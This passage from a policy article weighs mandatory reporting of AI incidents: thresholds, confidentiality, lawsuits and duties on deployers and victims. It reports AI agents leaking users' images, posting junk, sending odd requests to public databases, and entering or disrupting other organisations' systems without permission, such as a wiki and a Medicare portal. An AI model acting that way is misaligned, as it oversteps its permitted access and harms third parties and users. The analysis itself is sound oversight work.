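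Few seem to have done so, though nobody has published a count. Outside researchers had named perhaps 30 affected sites by the end of September, and some of their owners may have received notices. Even if all 30 had, about 70 recipients would remain unknown. Seetharaman and colleagues counted a little over 15 separate incidents that had become public by 25 September. An incident can involve several organisations, so this isn't directly comparable with the number of notices, but it also suggests that few recipients have done so.

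Many of these recipients probably got a notice about some junk posts or a few thousand odd requests to a public database, and saw nothing worth announcing. Others may have learned that their security was poor and decided that their customers didn't need to know. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, as in Dye's theory of why companies can keep bad news to themselves. A regulator with the full list could distinguish them by asking each recipient a few questions in confidence.

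Sometimes a developer can't notify the people affected by an incident, even if it wants to. OpenAI said on 25 September that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It trains models partly on users' material, after removing names and contact details to protect them. That makes it hard to trace an image to its owner, so the people affected may never find out. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people.

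### Paperwork and secrets

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that a sweeping duty to report would burden companies and produce information nobody needs. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he recommends focusing on critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities. He also warns that reports could lead to lawsuits.

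His concern about volume is reasonable. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. If a law required OpenAI to report every time an agent broke a rule, and agents did so in one run in a million, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Most of them might be as trivial as the paperwork violations that companies confessed to the US environmental agency.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, would address this by requiring reports only for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and smaller failures would be voluntary. That would limit the number of reports, but it would also exempt the wiki and Medicare portal incidents, which revealed more about how agents behave than many fatal accidents would.

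A better trigger would be an AI system entering, altering or disrupting someone else's computer system without permission. An engineer can usually tell from the logs whether this happened, without guessing at the risk of a catastrophe. This trigger would cover the wiki, the portal and Hugging Face. OpenAI searched its records using its own, similar criteria and produced a little over 100 notices, which a small government office could read. Companies could report everything else as totals, along with the number of runs, so that regulators could calculate rates.

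Jeanmarie replies that reporting protects a company in lawsuits, because the company must show that it acted reasonably, and taking part in an industry-wide safety scheme is evidence that it did. This is true if the company fixes the problem it reports, but if it does nothing, the report proves that it knew about the problem. Company lawyers will anticipate this, so a limited-use rule like Australia's for ransom payments would probably persuade them more than the promise of a better defence.

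Keeping reports confidential largely answers the objection that they could reveal how a model works or how to repeat an attack. California exempts such reports from its public records law, and EU officials must protect trade secrets. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the government what the flaw was, and the government closed the portal and moved the data before telling the public.

Confidentiality limits how useful the published summaries can be, though. Only a handful of companies build models large enough for California's law to cover. If the state's first yearly summary describes two incidents in any detail, readers will guess which companies were involved, and if it leaves the details out, they won't learn much. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that good government statistics would also help careful companies, which otherwise share the blame for what the worst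 one does. But the statistics can help a company in this way only if they identify it.

### Duties for everyone else

None of the three state laws would cover the company that makes the hospital's triage software, because it hasn't trained one of the largest models. They wouldn't cover the hospital either, because they don't regulate deployers.

Older rules fill part of the gap. If the American medical device regulator counts the software as a device, the hospital has ten working days to tell both the regulator and the manufacturer about a death the software may have caused. It must report a serious injury at least to the manufacturer. But some software that only advises clinicians isn't legally a device. The EU's high-risk rules are clearer because they explicitly cover emergency triage and require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the developer and the authorities, but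 they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In both systems, the duty starts only when somebody at the hospital connects the death with the software.

No AI law requires an affected party to report anything. That is right for patients, who have already been harmed and whose medical history is their own business. The case for exempting organisations is weaker when their silence puts others at risk. Under the AI laws, Services Australia could have fixed the portal and said nothing, and any organisation on OpenAI's list can do the same.

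In the Arup fraud, the victim was the only party that a reporting law could realistically have reached. Governments sometimes impose duties on victims of crime, as Australia does on businesses that pay a ransom. A similar rule could require companies to report losing more than, say, $1 million to AI impersonation. The reports would be confidential, and companies would not be penalized for having been fooled.

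A firm that badly wants to hide its loss may ignore a reporting rule, because nobody except perhaps its bank would know it had anything to report. Banks already send governments confidential reports about suspicious transfers, and since November 2024 the US Treasury has asked them to include a specific keyword when they suspect a deepfake.
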